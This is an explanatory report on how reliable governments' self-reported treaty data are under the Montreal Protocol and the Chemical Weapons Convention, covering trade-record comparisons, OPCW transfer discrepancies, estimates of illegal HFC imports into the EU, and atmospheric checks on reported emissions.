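# Reliability of state self-reports on treaty implementation and industry data

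## How treaty reports are made and how they can be wrong

Most treaties that limit an industrial activity rely on self-reports, which are figures or statements that a state or firm submits about its own conduct. A government that has promised to stop making a chemical, give up a class of weapons or keep its fishing fleet within a quota sends a report, usually every year, to the treaty's secretariat, a permanent office that works for all the member states. The secretariat compiles the reports, and the members use them to judge who has kept the agreement. Governments take most of their numbers from reports by chemical manufacturers, importers, laboratories and shipowners. Lawmakers have begun to use the same method for artificial intelligence, asking developers to report the computing power and data used to build a model.

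Two chemical treaties show how such a report is made. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the production and consumption of substances that damage the ozone layer. Since its Kigali Amendment of 2016, it has also covered hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that warm the climate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and opens parts of the civilian chemical industry to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

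### Quantities, declarations and narratives

Each party (member state) to the Montreal Protocol submits its main report under Article 7, stating how much of every controlled substance it produced, imported, exported, destroyed and used as feedstock in a calendar year. Feedstock is a controlled substance that a factory uses up in making another chemical. The current forms, in *Decision XXXVI/12* of the Meeting of the Parties, are six tables and a cover page that a named official signs.

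Under weapons treaties, a declaration lists sites, materials, activities or transfers. According to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to declare any weapons and weapons facilities, along with the relevant parts of its chemical industry. It must then make yearly declarations on industry. Some of these give national totals for a chemical, while others name a plant site and what it makes, so inspectors know where to visit. The thresholds for what a state must declare range from 1 kilogram a year for the most tightly controlled of the chemicals with some civilian use to 200 tonnes for ordinary organic chemicals.

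Narrative and questionnaire reports describe the laws a government has passed to carry out a treaty, the offices it has set up, and how ready it judges itself to be. Article 9 of the Montreal Protocol calls for a report every two years on research and public awareness, but the Montreal Protocol Implementation Committee's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) counts only five submissions from three parties in ten years. By contrast, 158 of the 163 parties that had ratified the Kigali Amendment by July 2025 had notified the Secretariat that they had set up a licensing system for trade in HFCs. As noted in the Committee's discussions, however, nobody has an independent means of verifying whether such a system meets the Protocol's requirements.

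### From the plant to the secretariat

A factory operator takes the annual production figure for a controlled substance from a flow meter, a weighbridge or the sales ledger, so the figure includes any error in the instrument or the bookkeeping. The operator may also be the only one who knows what the buyer intended to do with the product. National law determines which firms must report, in what categories and above what size. If a firm is not covered by the law or ignores it, its figures are missing from the national total, and no later step will automatically add them. An office in the responsible ministry (a "national ozone unit" for the Montreal Protocol, a "National Authority" for the Chemical Weapons Convention) adds up the firms' returns, compares them with licences and customs records where it has them, and sends the completed form abroad.

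Each of these steps has failed somewhere. The Implementation Committee, ten member states that review compliance under the Protocol, spent much of its July 2025 meeting on countries that wanted to revise HFC figures they had already submitted. The Committee's report gives their explanations:

- In Tuvalu a survey turned up four importers that had traded without a licence. None could produce an invoice, and one had gone out of business.
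- Customs officers in Niue had recorded a common refrigerant blend as other substances, because the customs tariff had no code for it.
- The Cook Islands had reported one HFC as another with a similar name, and had overstated their consumption as a result.
- In Nigeria the agency that issues import permits supplied a list of imports but withheld customs data as confidential, so the ozone unit estimated from what end users told it. The eventual revision raised the 2020 figure about fivefold.
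- Armenia had no customs information on goods that entered legally from its partners in the Eurasian Economic Union, a single customs territory, and no formal paperwork for HFCs that people had bought online.

Officials also make mistakes when they fill in the form. Côte d'Ivoire told the Secretariat that a data-entry error had inflated its reported volumes for every HFC. One Committee member said that problems often arise when a country's ozone officer changes.

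These cases are a good guide to where errors enter reports, but they are poor evidence of how common or large those errors are. They come from governments that asked for a correction, most of them small importers with a handful of trading firms. The requests concerned years that count towards a baseline, the reported past level used to set later limits. A large producer whose factories misreport has no comparable reason to come forward.

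### How a tonne leaves the limit

Parties send the Secretariat gross tonnages and the Secretariat does the arithmetic. In their basic form, the definitions are:

Production = amount produced − amount destroyed − amount used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

The Secretariat multiplies each term by the substance's ozone-depleting potential (its damage to ozone per tonne relative to the reference gas CFC-11) and adds up the results for each group of substances. For HFCs it uses global-warming potential instead. The limits apply to these totals.

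"Consumption" here is an accounting term and does not mean use. For instance, refrigerant inside an imported air conditioner does not count towards the importing country's consumption. The total can also be negative. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) lists the European Union's 2025 consumption of carbon tetrachloride, a solvent and chemical raw material, as about −8,486 weighted tonnes. A negative value means the party destroyed or exported more than it produced and imported that year, for example by drawing on stockpiles.

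The feedstock deduction matters most for accuracy. For example, a hypothetical country may consume up to 100 tonnes of a substance whose ozone-depleting potential is 1. Its one factory makes 1,000 tonnes. The government reports 900 tonnes as feedstock, but the factory sold 60 of those tonnes to a maker of insulating foam that will leak the gas into the air.

| Tonnes | As reported | As it happened |
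|---|---|---|
| Total amount produced | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Destroyed | 20 | 20 |
| Used as feedstock | 900 | 840 |
| **Production** | **80** | **140** |
| Imports | 50 | 50 |
| Exports | 30 | 30 |
| **Consumption** | **100** | **160** |

The country reports that it is exactly at its limit, but it is actually 60 per cent over. An auditor who weighed everything that left the factory would miss the error, because the total is correct and only the label on 60 of the tonnes is false. Someone would have to trace the product to the buyer to find it.

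The production form gives little help with that. For essential or critical uses, the party must cite the decision by which the members approved the exemption, but for feedstock it enters only a tonnage. Other exclusions work the same way. Methyl bromide, a fumigant, is left out of the total when it is meant for quarantine or pre-shipment treatment of goods, and one party's apparent excess for 2024 disappeared once the party confirmed that purpose.

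The Secretariat puts feedstock use of all controlled substances in 2024 at about 2.2 million tonnes, across 20 parties. Countries also reported making almost 596,000 tonnes of substances that the Protocol has formally phased out, 93 per cent of it for feedstock. Producing countries labelled about 551,000 tonnes as feedstock for domestic use. If one per cent of that had gone elsewhere, about 5,500 tonnes would have escaped a limit that is zero apart from exemptions. This calculation shows that a small inaccuracy in the form's feedstock column could hide thousands of tonnes, though it is not evidence that any diversion took place.

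### What a reporting rate measures

By 28 August 2026, the date of its report, the Secretariat had Article 7 data for 2024 from all 198 parties except Armenia. Of the parties that reported, 170 had met the deadline of 30 September 2025. All parties have reported for every year from 1986 to 2023.

The Chemical Weapons Convention does less well on the same measure. The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) records that 76 of 193 member states declared their 2024 activities on time and that 101 had declared them a year later. Seventy-two states declared their 2025 activities on time. The two treaties are hard to compare, though, because many states have no chemical activity above the declaration thresholds. Eleven of the 101 filed a "nil" declaration to say so. If a state has filed nothing, an outsider cannot tell whether it has nothing to declare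 or has not checked.

These numbers don't show whether the reports are true. A party that sends a wrong figure still counts as having reported, and the five parties that later corrected their 2024 figures counted even before the corrections. Côte d'Ivoire sent new HFC data for 2019 to 2024, marked them as provisional, and withdrew them when it learned that the Committee would have to review them. That left the Secretariat with figures for 2019 to 2022 that the government itself had called inflated. The Committee found the country at fault only for 2023, the one year for which it had no HFC figure.

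Timeliness is the easiest property of a report to observe, and the one that the Protocol's members check most regularly. Each annual meeting adopts a list of parties that have not reported and declares them in non-compliance. A party that misses the September deadline but files before the meeting adopts the list stays off it, as 29 of the 35 late reporters did for 2023. A late government therefore has some reason to send whatever figure it has.

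A report is complete if it includes everything that should have been reported. The Secretariat can check forms for empty cells, which may stand for zero or for missing data. More than 70 parties left blanks in 2012. Eight did for 2024, and all eight explained them when asked. Checking for blanks would not have revealed Tuvalu's unlicensed importers, who could be missed even if a form had a number in every cell. The long dispute over Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons was also largely about what the declaration left out.

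A report is correct if what it says is true. It can be correct or complete without being both. For example, every plant on a list may exist and make what the government declared, while another plant is missing from the list. An inspector who visits only the declared plants tests whether the report is correct but learns little about whether it is complete.

Two figures are comparable if they measure the same thing. About 25 developing countries a year have sent their Montreal Protocol data on forms that were designed for the treaty's aid fund and lack some of the required categories. Some countries report refrigerant blends and others the pure ingredients, and the fund's staff find the two sets of data difficult to reconcile. When a cargo leaves port in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer report it in different years, so their figures can disagree even if neither has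 made a mistake.

### Why secretariats rarely reject a figure

Member states write the treaties and pay for the secretariats, and they have generally kept the authority to find one another at fault. A secretariat that thought a figure was false would also need evidence, and often the only data it has are those the state sent. So it checks those data for gaps, calculates totals, compares them with the treaty's limit and writes letters.

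In 2025 the Implementation Committee noted "with serious concern" that North Korea had not explained its 2021 figures for one group of chemicals. North Korea itself had reported producing 24.81 weighted tonnes and consuming 58.03, although it had promised no more than 24.80 and 58.00. If the government had reported 24.79 and 57.99, the Committee would have had no excess to question for that year, whatever the factories had made.

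A party may change an ordinary yearly figure by sending an explanatory note. To change a baseline figure, the Committee asks for licences, customs papers or invoices, and the full membership has to approve the change. This is the closest thing to a power to reject data, and the Committee has used it. Of the 12 requests to revise HFC baselines that it discussed in the decade to October 2024, it had approved two. But turning down a revision leaves in force the earlier self-reported figure, which the government now says is wrong. The reporting instructions also allow a party to send its best possible estimate for a baseline year if it has no actual data. Since July 2025 the Secretariat has declined to treat any data as provisional, so a government cannot flag doubts about its own figures for long.

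The OPCW has inspectors, so it has more evidence, but it still begins by writing to the state when a declaration is doubtful. If an error or omission prevents the staff from determining whether a site is open to inspection, and the state does not answer within 90 days, the staff inform the Executive Council, the body of member states that oversees them. The state then supplies the replacement page itself.

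### Kinds of error, and what makes a check independent

Random error scatters figures above and below the true value, so it tends to cancel out over many firms and years. Systematic bias pushes figures in the same direction each time, so adding more reports does not reduce it. For example, if a tariff has no code for a refrigerant, customs records will not identify that refrigerant in any shipment. Omission leaves out a firm, site, substance or transaction. Falsification is knowingly making a false statement.

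A wrong number alone is seldom enough to identify the cause of the error. In the invented country above, the Secretariat would receive the same figure in each of three cases. A clerk at the factory might have put the 60 tonnes in the wrong column. The ministry might, as a rule of thumb, count every sale to a chemical company as feedstock. Or the factory's manager might have lied and the ministry passed the lie on in good faith, in which case the national report is false although no official falsified anything.

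Outside evidence can show that a figure is wrong, even when it cannot show why, but only if the evidence is independent. The main condition is that neither the reporting government nor the reporting firm supplied the evidence or could alter it. A second report from the same office is not independent. If a ministry's figures for the ozone treaty match its figures for the aid fund, the match shows only that the ministry has been consistent. Invoices are better evidence because sellers write them for commercial reasons before any question about the treaty comes up. However, they reach the Committee through the government whose figure is in doubt, and they may cover only part of that figure. Guinea's invoices accounted for about 90 per cent of its proposed figure for 2020 and about half for each of the next two years.

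A usable check must also measure the same quantity as the report, or one related to it by a known calculation, with a margin of error smaller than the discrepancy in question. To test completeness, it must be able to detect undeclared activity. Whoever carries out the check should be free to publish unwelcome results.

Import and export figures can also lose their independence unintentionally. Morocco had no customs codes for HFCs before 2022, so it based its import figures for 2020 and 2021 partly on what exporting countries had reported shipping to it. Agreement between its figures and theirs for those years would therefore prove very little.

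## Comparing exporters' and importers' records

When goods cross a border, the exporting country usually records what left and where it was going, and the importing country records what arrived and where it came from. Statisticians call these paired figures mirror statistics, because one country's exports should reappear as its partner's imports. Comparing them costs little, since both records already exist, and works for any traded good, from refrigerants to computer chips. It also nearly meets the main condition for an independent check, because the government that files one figure normally has no part in producing the other.

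### How the comparison works

An analyst chooses one product, two countries and one year, and subtracts:

Gap = exports that country A recorded to B − imports that country B recorded from A

The two figures are comparable only if they are in the same unit and cover the same products. Both countries must also use the same rule for naming a trading partner, and the analyst must allow for time at sea. Treaty bodies compare weights, but economists who compare money values have a further problem, because many countries include freight and insurance in the value of imports but not of exports.

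The Chemical Weapons Convention has a formal version of this test. The Convention lists the chemicals it controls in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers the warfare agents and their closest relatives, which have almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some civilian uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. Every year each state declares its total imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, broken down by trading partner, and OPCW staff compare the declarations. A mismatch above a set threshold is called a transfer discrepancy. The threshold is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3 chemicals and 1 tonne, 100 kilograms or 1 kilogram for Schedule 2 chemicals, depending on the chemical. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) explains that a discrepancy can arise because only one of the two states declares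 a transfer, or because the quantities they declare are too far apart.

The OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* gives a hypothetical example involving two similar industrial chemicals, methyldiethanolamine and triethanolamine. State A declares that it exported 55 tonnes of methyldiethanolamine to State B, but State B declares importing 20. The 35-tonne gap exceeds the threshold, so OPCW staff write to both governments. State A checks its files and finds that it had recorded 20 tonnes of triethanolamine as methyldiethanolamine.

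| Tonnes | A's exports, first version | A's exports, corrected | B's imports | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyldiethanolamine | 55 | 35 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| Triethanolamine | 11 | 31 | 32 | −21 | −1 |
| **Both** | **66** | **66** | **52** | **14** | **14** |

State A had originally declared its 11 tonnes of triethanolamine only as "less than 30 tonnes", as the rules allow, so the staff had no exact figure to compare. After the correction, both gaps are below 30 tonnes, and the OPCW no longer counts a discrepancy. State A still reports shipping 14 tonnes more in total than State B reports receiving, because the correction only moved 20 tonnes from one chemical to the other. Nobody has to explain the remaining 15-tonne gap for methyldiethanolamine, although it is three quarters of the amount State B says it imported.

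### Why honest records disagree

Most of the guidance lists innocent mistakes and differences that arise without any mistake. For example, a cargo at sea when the year ends produces a discrepancy in that year and the next. Once a government reports the cause, the staff deduct the cargo's tonnage from both discrepancies.

Transit causes similar problems. If a cargo changes ships on the way, the exporter may name the country where it stopped instead of its final destination. The transit country then has no import to match the export, and the destination country has an import with no matching export. Chemicals can also pass through a free port without the government's knowledge.

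Governments don't always mean the same thing by "import", either. In 2008 the Convention's members agreed to define imports, exports and transit by the physical movement of the chemical, but customs law often applies a different test. A drum in a bonded warehouse has arrived in the country, but its owner may not yet have cleared it for sale there. A government that copies its declaration from customs entries may count the drum later than its trading partner does, or never.

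Trade in a particular chemical can be impossible to identify from customs codes because several chemicals may share one code. Until 2017, seven scheduled chemicals, including phosgene and phosphorus trichloride, shared a single code in the international customs tariff. The 2017 edition introduced more specific codes for the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals, although methyldiethanolamine still shares its code with a closely related chemical.

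Mixtures are even harder to compare. A state need not declare a mixture that contains 30 per cent or less of a Schedule 3 chemical, or of most Schedule 2 chemicals, but it may set a stricter national limit. In one of the guidance's examples, the exporter counts mixtures containing more than 10 per cent of the chemical and declares 25.8 tonnes, while the importer uses the 30 per cent limit and declares 21 tonnes. Both have followed the rules, yet the 4.8-tonne difference is nearly five times the threshold for that chemical. In another example, the exporter declares 58 tonnes of a commercial mixture under the mixture's own registry number, while the importer declares the mixture's two ingredients separately, as 22.6 and 35.4 tonnes. The OPCW's system shows three discrepancies, even though the importer's figures also add up to 58 tonnes.

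The Convention applies its weight threshold to the national total, but some governments ask only firms that individually exceed it to report. Several small exporters can then together ship a declarable quantity without their government knowing. Firms also make clerical errors, such as reporting litres as kilograms, and "1,500 tonnes" means fifteen hundred tonnes in some countries and one and a half in others.

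A government that has checked its data and found nothing wrong can select "not identified" on the reply form, which confirms its original figure. If both trading partners do this, the OPCW has two confirmed figures that still differ.

### How often chemical declarations disagree

In its annual report for 2024, the OPCW (2025) counted 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals in the declarations for 2023. Of these, 807 were above the threshold, and 567 of those (70 per cent) showed discrepancies, involving 89 states. For 2019, the Stimson Center reports discrepancies in 581 of 817 transfers above the threshold (71 per cent), involving 92 states, and describes earlier rates as consistent with that. The rate hardly changed between 2019 and 2023, even though the better customs codes were available throughout.

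OPCW staff had already reviewed the explanations that governments gave for the 2015 discrepancies. According to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017), the most common causes were differences in how states had carried out the members' decisions on declaring trade and in how they collected their data. The survey asked governments whether their figures came from firms, customs or licences, what thresholds they applied, and whether they had adopted the new codes. It also asked whether the customs service lacked the authority to share trade data with the office that writes the declaration. Nigeria's ozone unit faced a similar problem when it could not get customs data from another agency.

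These causes are forms of systematic bias, which would explain why the rate is so stable. A government that leaves out small traders will leave them out every year. But the evidence about causes is also self-reported. The state chooses an explanation from a drop-down menu, and the OPCW usually has no shipping record of its own to check it against, so a government that wanted to hide a diversion could choose "drafting error".

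The 70 per cent figure is a poor measure of how inaccurate declarations are. The annual report counts mismatched transfers but does not total the tonnes in dispute, so a 2-tonne difference in a Schedule 2 chemical counts the same as a missing shipload of a Schedule 3 chemical. Declared trade for 2023 came to about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals and 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals. The 70 per cent figure does show how hard it would be to find a real diversion by comparing records, because if most of the 567 discrepancies have innocent causes, a dangerous one would look much like the rest until somebody traced the shipment.

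Governments do far better with Schedule 1 chemicals, because they notify the OPCW of each transfer individually. They declared 29 such transfers for 2023, and the sender and the receiver had both notified and declared 28 of them. Recording individual shipments appears to prevent much of the confusion that yearly totals cause, although 29 shipments are much easier to track than the trade of the whole chemical industry. Comparing records is impossible when one partner is outside the treaty, because that country owes the OPCW no declaration. Seven states declared exports of Schedule 3 chemicals to three such countries.

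### World trade in ozone-depleting substances and HFCs

For the Montreal Protocol, the main worry about trade figures has been smuggling. The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group in London, has investigated the illegal refrigerant trade since the mid-1990s. According to EIA's *Fakes, Fraud and F-Gases* (2026), the first large wave began when the United States and the European Union banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants that the Protocol phased out first. Developing countries had more time to comply and their factories were increasing production, so CFCs were cheap there and expensive in the United States and the European Union. Some smugglers passed off newly made gas as recycled. The illegal trade later spread to developing countries as their limits took effect, and to the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

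Mirror statistics should help detect such trade, since smuggled gas may appear in the exporter's records but not in the importer's. The Ozone Secretariat publishes world totals for exports and imports, and the share of each tonnage for which the reporting country named its trading partner. The gap in the table below is exports minus imports.

| Year | Exports (tonnes) | Imports (tonnes) | Gap (tonnes) | Exports with destination named | Imports with source named |
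|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 343,689 | 418,609 | −74,920 | 69.9% | 28.0% |
| 2016 | 211,308 | 212,135 | −827 | 99.3% | 64.1% |
| 2019 | 238,935 | 429,575 | −190,640 | 87.6% | 71.6% |
| 2021 | 649,549 | 537,246 | 112,303 | 92.8% | 61.9% |
| 2024 | 642,927 | 607,251 | 35,676 | 99.0% | 72.0% |

In 2024, reported exports exceeded reported imports by about 36,000 tonnes, or 5.5 per cent of exports. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but so would cargoes at sea on 31 December and importers that failed to report. In 2013, reported imports exceeded reported exports by 75,000 tonnes. Undeclared imports cannot explain that gap, because they would make the import total too small.

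The gap was largest in 2019, when recorded imports were 80 per cent higher than recorded exports. The likely reason is a change in which countries reported HFCs. A party has to report a substance only from the year the rules on it take effect for that party, and the Kigali Amendment on HFCs took effect in 2019 for the first countries to ratify it. Importing countries that had joined the amendment would have reported HFCs from exporting countries that had not joined. Many developing countries had to supply baseline HFC figures for 2020 to 2022, and recorded exports more than doubled in 2020. This explanation is inferred from the timing, but it shows how a change in who reports can produce a gap too large for smuggling to plausibly explain.

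Even a small gap between the world totals can hide disagreements between countries, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In 2016 the totals differed by 827 tonnes, less than half of one per cent, but many pairs of countries could still have disagreed. Checking this requires comparing countries two at a time, which is possible only if both name their partners. Exporters now name the destination for nearly all of their tonnage. Importers may leave out the source, and 71 of the 167 parties that reported imports for 2024 did so for all their imports. About 171,000 tonnes of recorded imports that year had no stated origin.

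The OPCW's staff match declarations and write to both sides, whereas the Ozone Secretariat passes on figures and leaves the follow-up largely to governments. In May 2026 the Secretariat sent the 2024 export data to the 161 countries that exporters had named as destinations. It sends import data only to exporting countries that ask for them. It invited 71 countries to ask, and 25 did. The figures are totals by group of chemicals and arrive more than a year after the trade, so a customs officer could hardly use them to stop a particular shipment.

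Under a voluntary arrangement called informal prior informed consent, the exporting country's officials can ask the importing country, before a cargo leaves, whether it expects the shipment and has licensed the buyer. EIA reports that 112 countries and the EU take part. They raised 5,834 queries in 2023–24, and by one estimate the arrangement has prevented at least 7,000 tonnes of illegal trade in a decade. But most trade takes place outside it, and proposals to make it formal met significant resistance at a workshop for the Protocol's members in December 2025.

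### Three attempts to measure illegal imports into the EU

Analysts have tried hardest in the European Union to estimate smuggling from the gap between exporters' and importers' records. Since 2015 the EU has capped the HFCs that companies may put on its market and given producers and importers yearly quotas. The cap is in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO2e), the weight of each gas multiplied by its global-warming potential. In 2018 it fell to 63 per cent of its starting level, or about 101 million tonnes. Prices rose steeply in anticipation of the cut. At the peak, the most strongly warming HFCs cost 6 to 13 times as much as in 2015, according to the European Commission, which runs the quota system.

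An importer without enough quota can declare gas at customs but leave it out of its report to the EU's HFC registry. The European Commission's *Indications of illegal HFC trade based on an analysis of data* (2019) calls this misreporting and distinguishes it from customs evasion, in which the gas never appears in a proper customs declaration. An analyst can look for misreporting by comparing the registry with customs data from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, but needs a record from outside the EU to look for customs evasion.

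EIA set out to measure misreporting. In April 2019, before companies' figures for 2018 were available, it estimated from customs data and earlier years how much gas had used up quota. In millions of tonnes of CO2e, the calculation was:

production 49.6 + imports 119.4 − exports 48.5 − exempt uses 14.2 + quota passed to equipment importers 11.1 = 117.4

EIA published a result of 117.5 million tonnes, 16.3 million over the quota. Six months later the European Commission repeated the calculation with the figures companies had reported and got 100.2 million, just under the quota. EIA had overestimated production by 14.3 million tonnes and had not accounted for gas that companies had destroyed or stored. The Commission accepted that EIA's assumptions had looked reasonable at the time. Companies had reported 111 million tonnes of imports to the registry, compared with 109 million in Eurostat's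 data.

The Commission's correction is convincing, but Eurostat's data support only the import figure. The figures for production, destruction and stocks come from the companies themselves. The close match on imports is also not evidence of how much customs evasion occurs, because the same importer supplies both the registry report and the customs declaration, and smugglers don't file either one. The Commission concluded that most of the illegal trade was probably customs evasion.

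HFC producers tried to measure illegal HFC trade through their trade body, the European FluoroCarbons Technical Committee (EFCTC), which represents Arkema, Chemours, Daikin Chemical, Honeywell and Koura. EFCTC hired Oxera, an economics consultancy, to compare Chinese export data with Eurostat's import data. *Illegal Refrigerant Imports Could Be As Much As One Third* (EFCTC, June 2020) put illegal trade in 2018 at up to 34 million tonnes of CO2e, or 33 per cent of the quota. An EFCTC infographic (2020) splits that figure in two. Chinese exports to the EU were 27 per cent higher than the imports in Eurostat's data, a gap of 19 million tonnes. The other 15 million came from a rise in Chinese exports to the EU's neighbours, which EFCTC judged too large for normal market growth and therefore probably destined for the EU.

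Only the 19 million tonnes is a gap between exporters' and importers' records. The 15 million tonnes depends on a judgement about how much refrigerant countries such as Ukraine and Turkey needed, and on the assumption that the excess crossed a second border. Oxera was more careful than its client, EFCTC. It said that trade statistics alone cannot prove or disprove illegal trade, described the data as consistent with it, and left EFCTC to calculate the illegal amount.

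The European Commission had already examined similar Chinese data, which industry had bought from Chinese sources and passed on. It found a large gap between Chinese exports and EU imports in 2016, none in 2017 and another in 2018. Smuggling doesn't easily explain this pattern, because the incentive to smuggle was at least as strong in 2017 as in 2016, when prices had barely risen. Nobody could tell the Commission how the data had been collected or checked. Exporters may also not know a cargo's final destination. Landlocked Austria hardly appeared in the Chinese figures, presumably because its gas arrives through other countries' ports. Similarly, a container that a Chinese exporter lists as bound for Rotterdam could travel on to Switzerland and never become an EU import.

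EFCTC issued new estimates in February 2021, as JARN reported in *New data* (2021). Cooling Post's *Illegal refrigerant market hit 31MtCO2e in 2019* gives them as up to 31 million tonnes of illegal imports for 2019 and up to 73 million for 2018 and 2019 together. That implies 42 million for 2018, nearly a quarter more than the earlier figure of 34 million. EFCTC attributed the increase to "a data integrity issue". The Commission's position changed less. Cooling Post's *Commission questions illegal F-gas figures* reports that in 2020 the Commission acknowledged "clear evidence" of illegal imports but maintained that the Chinese data could not support a sound estimate. Its 2022 evaluation of the law again judged an accurate estimate "not feasible".

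| | Interest | Records compared | Estimate for 2018 (CO2e) | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Campaigns for tighter controls and a move away from HFCs | Customs data and projected company figures against the quota | Up to 16.3 million tonnes, not counting smuggling past customs | In 2026, quotes an industry estimate of up to 30% of the market |
| EFCTC, using data from Oxera | Members sell legal HFCs, which smuggled gas undercuts | Chinese exports against EU imports, plus growth in neighbouring countries | Up to 34 million tonnes | Revised to about 42 million |
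| European Commission | Runs the quota system | Company reports against customs data; Chinese exports against EU imports | None | Still declined to give one in 2022 |

EIA's 16 million tonnes and EFCTC's "up to" 34 million tonnes are estimates of different things, though people often quote them as rival estimates. EIA measured gas that passed through customs without quota, while EFCTC looked for gas missing from customs data, so the Commission's rebuttal of EIA does not refute EFCTC. EFCTC's figure is probably too high in assuming that the whole gap is illegal, but it is not a true upper limit because it leaves out any gas that had left China under a false name.

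All three bodies accept that smuggling takes place. The European Commission credits the law with cutting demand for the gases it covers by 13 per cent compared with what would have happened without it, but its figures for demand and emissions leave out illegal imports because it had no estimate of them.

### What seizures and prices add

Seizures are direct proof of smuggling, which trade statistics cannot provide. EIA collects reports of seizures from the media, customs services and treaty records. It counted about 250 tonnes of HFCs seized in Europe in 2023 and about 670 tonnes in 2024, most of them in Italy. In 2025, Italian officers seized 14 tonnes in a single case and a Spanish tax investigation uncovered 53 tonnes. Worldwide, a yearly World Customs Organization operation resulted in seizures of about 345 tonnes of ozone-depleting substances and HFCs in 2024 and 168 tonnes in 2025.

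These amounts are small compared with the estimates. Even if all 670 tonnes had been R404A, one of the most strongly warming common refrigerants, they would have equalled only about 2.6 million tonnes of CO2e. This doesn't show that the estimates are too high, because nobody knows what share of smuggled gas the authorities catch. The reasons for changes from year to year are also unclear. EIA's earlier report, *More Chilling Than Ever*, found that seizures had fallen, but EIA could not say whether enforcement had weakened or smugglers had changed their methods. EIA is equally unsure whether seizures rose in 2024 because there was more smuggling or because the authorities searched more.

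The Montreal Protocol's members have repeatedly invited one another to report proven cases of illegal trade to the Ozone Secretariat, but reporting is voluntary. The Secretariat has called the number of reported cases "quite low" compared with the potential scale of the trade.

Advertised prices can also point to illegal trade, and they don't depend on border records. Between July 2025 and January 2026, EIA collected 50 advertisements for HFCs on Facebook's marketplace in Poland. Sellers asked an average of €21 a kilogram for R404A in refillable cylinders, when service companies normally paid €80. At mid-2025 prices, a trader who had to buy quota would have paid about €62 a kilogram for the quota alone. Reclaimed gas needs no quota, but it usually cost €70 or more. Most of the advertised gas was therefore probably illegal, though 50 advertisements are weak evidence of the size of the market.

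EIA's investigators also posed as buyers in Italy in 2025. One trader's representative boasted of exceeding his company's quota. Another offered R404A but said he would have to list a different product on the invoice. A senior colleague later withdrew the offer. These are salesmen's unproven claims, and EIA chose to look where it expected to find offences. Still, the proposed false invoice is worrying because the Protocol's Implementation Committee accepts invoices, among other documents, when a government wants to correct its figures.

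A 2024 EU law requires member states to link their customs systems to the HFC registry, so that officers can check whether an importer has quota left while the cargo is still at the border. According to EIA in February 2026, Belgium might be the only country to have done this. The yearly quota is due to fall from about 43 million to 22 million tonnes of CO2e in 2027, which will probably raise prices and make smuggling more profitable.

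### What a gap can prove

A gap shows that at least one of the two records is wrong or that they count different things, but not which record is at fault. To establish an offence, an investigator has to trace the gap to particular consignments and find out what happened to each. A gap is more suspicious if it persists after corrections for timing, codes and transit, if it is concentrated in products with a large price difference, and if it widens when limits tighten. The EU's gap with China met some of these conditions in 2018, but it was also present in 2016 and absent in 2017, which counts against a simple explanation.

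Under the Montreal Protocol, imports raise a country's consumption and exports lower it. A government close to its limit therefore gains by overstating exports, and its trading partner gains by understating imports. If both misreport separately, recorded exports will tend to exceed recorded imports, so agreement between their records is somewhat more informative than it would be if both gained from the same falsehood. In baseline years, the importer can instead have a reason to overstate imports, because a higher figure may earn it a larger limit.

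Agreement between the two records is much weaker evidence that they are accurate if both come from the same source, such as the exporter's paperwork. Prozon, a Polish organisation that tests refrigerants, found R404A in cylinders sold as R449A, a blend with about a third of R404A's warming effect. Suppose an exporter ships 100 tonnes of R404A labelled as R449A, and officials in both countries copy the name from the label. Each government records 100 tonnes of R449A, or about 140,000 tonnes of CO2e, when the true figure is about 392,000. The records match, and only a chemical test of the gas would expose the error.

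Comparing trade records also cannot detect a substance that never crosses a border. These records could not reveal CFC-11 that factories made and sold illegally within one country, so scientists had to look for it in the air.

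## Checking reported production against the atmosphere

For decades, manufacturers used CFC-11 to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Once the gas escapes, it stays in the air for about 50 years on average, and winds spread it around the world. A few remote stations can therefore measure what everyone has released, including people who file no reports. Research institutes and weather agencies run most of these stations and have no part in compiling production figures. Members of the Montreal Protocol report how much their factories made, so to check those reports, scientists have to estimate emissions from the concentration in the air, and then production from emissions.

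### From a concentration to a source

The simplest calculation treats the atmosphere as one box of well-mixed air. Emissions add gas to the box, while sunlight and chemical reactions slowly remove it. The lifetime of a gas is the amount in the atmosphere divided by the amount removed each year. It follows that:

Emissions = yearly change in the atmospheric amount + (atmospheric amount ÷ lifetime)

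HFC-23, a waste gas from factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22, is a convenient example. *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) gives an average HFC-23 concentration of 36.8 parts per trillion (ppt) for 2023, up 0.97 ppt from 2022. One ppt of HFC-23 throughout the atmosphere weighs about 12,400 tonnes, and the gas has a lifetime of about 228 years.

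| Step | Calculation | Tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the atmosphere | 0.97 × 12,400 | 12,000 |
| Replacement of gas that broke down | 36.8 × 12,400 ÷ 228 | 2,000 |
| **Emissions** | | **14,000** |

The panel, which advises the Protocol's members, used a 12-box model and estimated 14,200 tonnes, give or take 700. HFC-23's atmospheric lifetime hardly affects the estimate because so little of the gas breaks down in a year. For gases that break down faster, the lifetime can be a major source of error.

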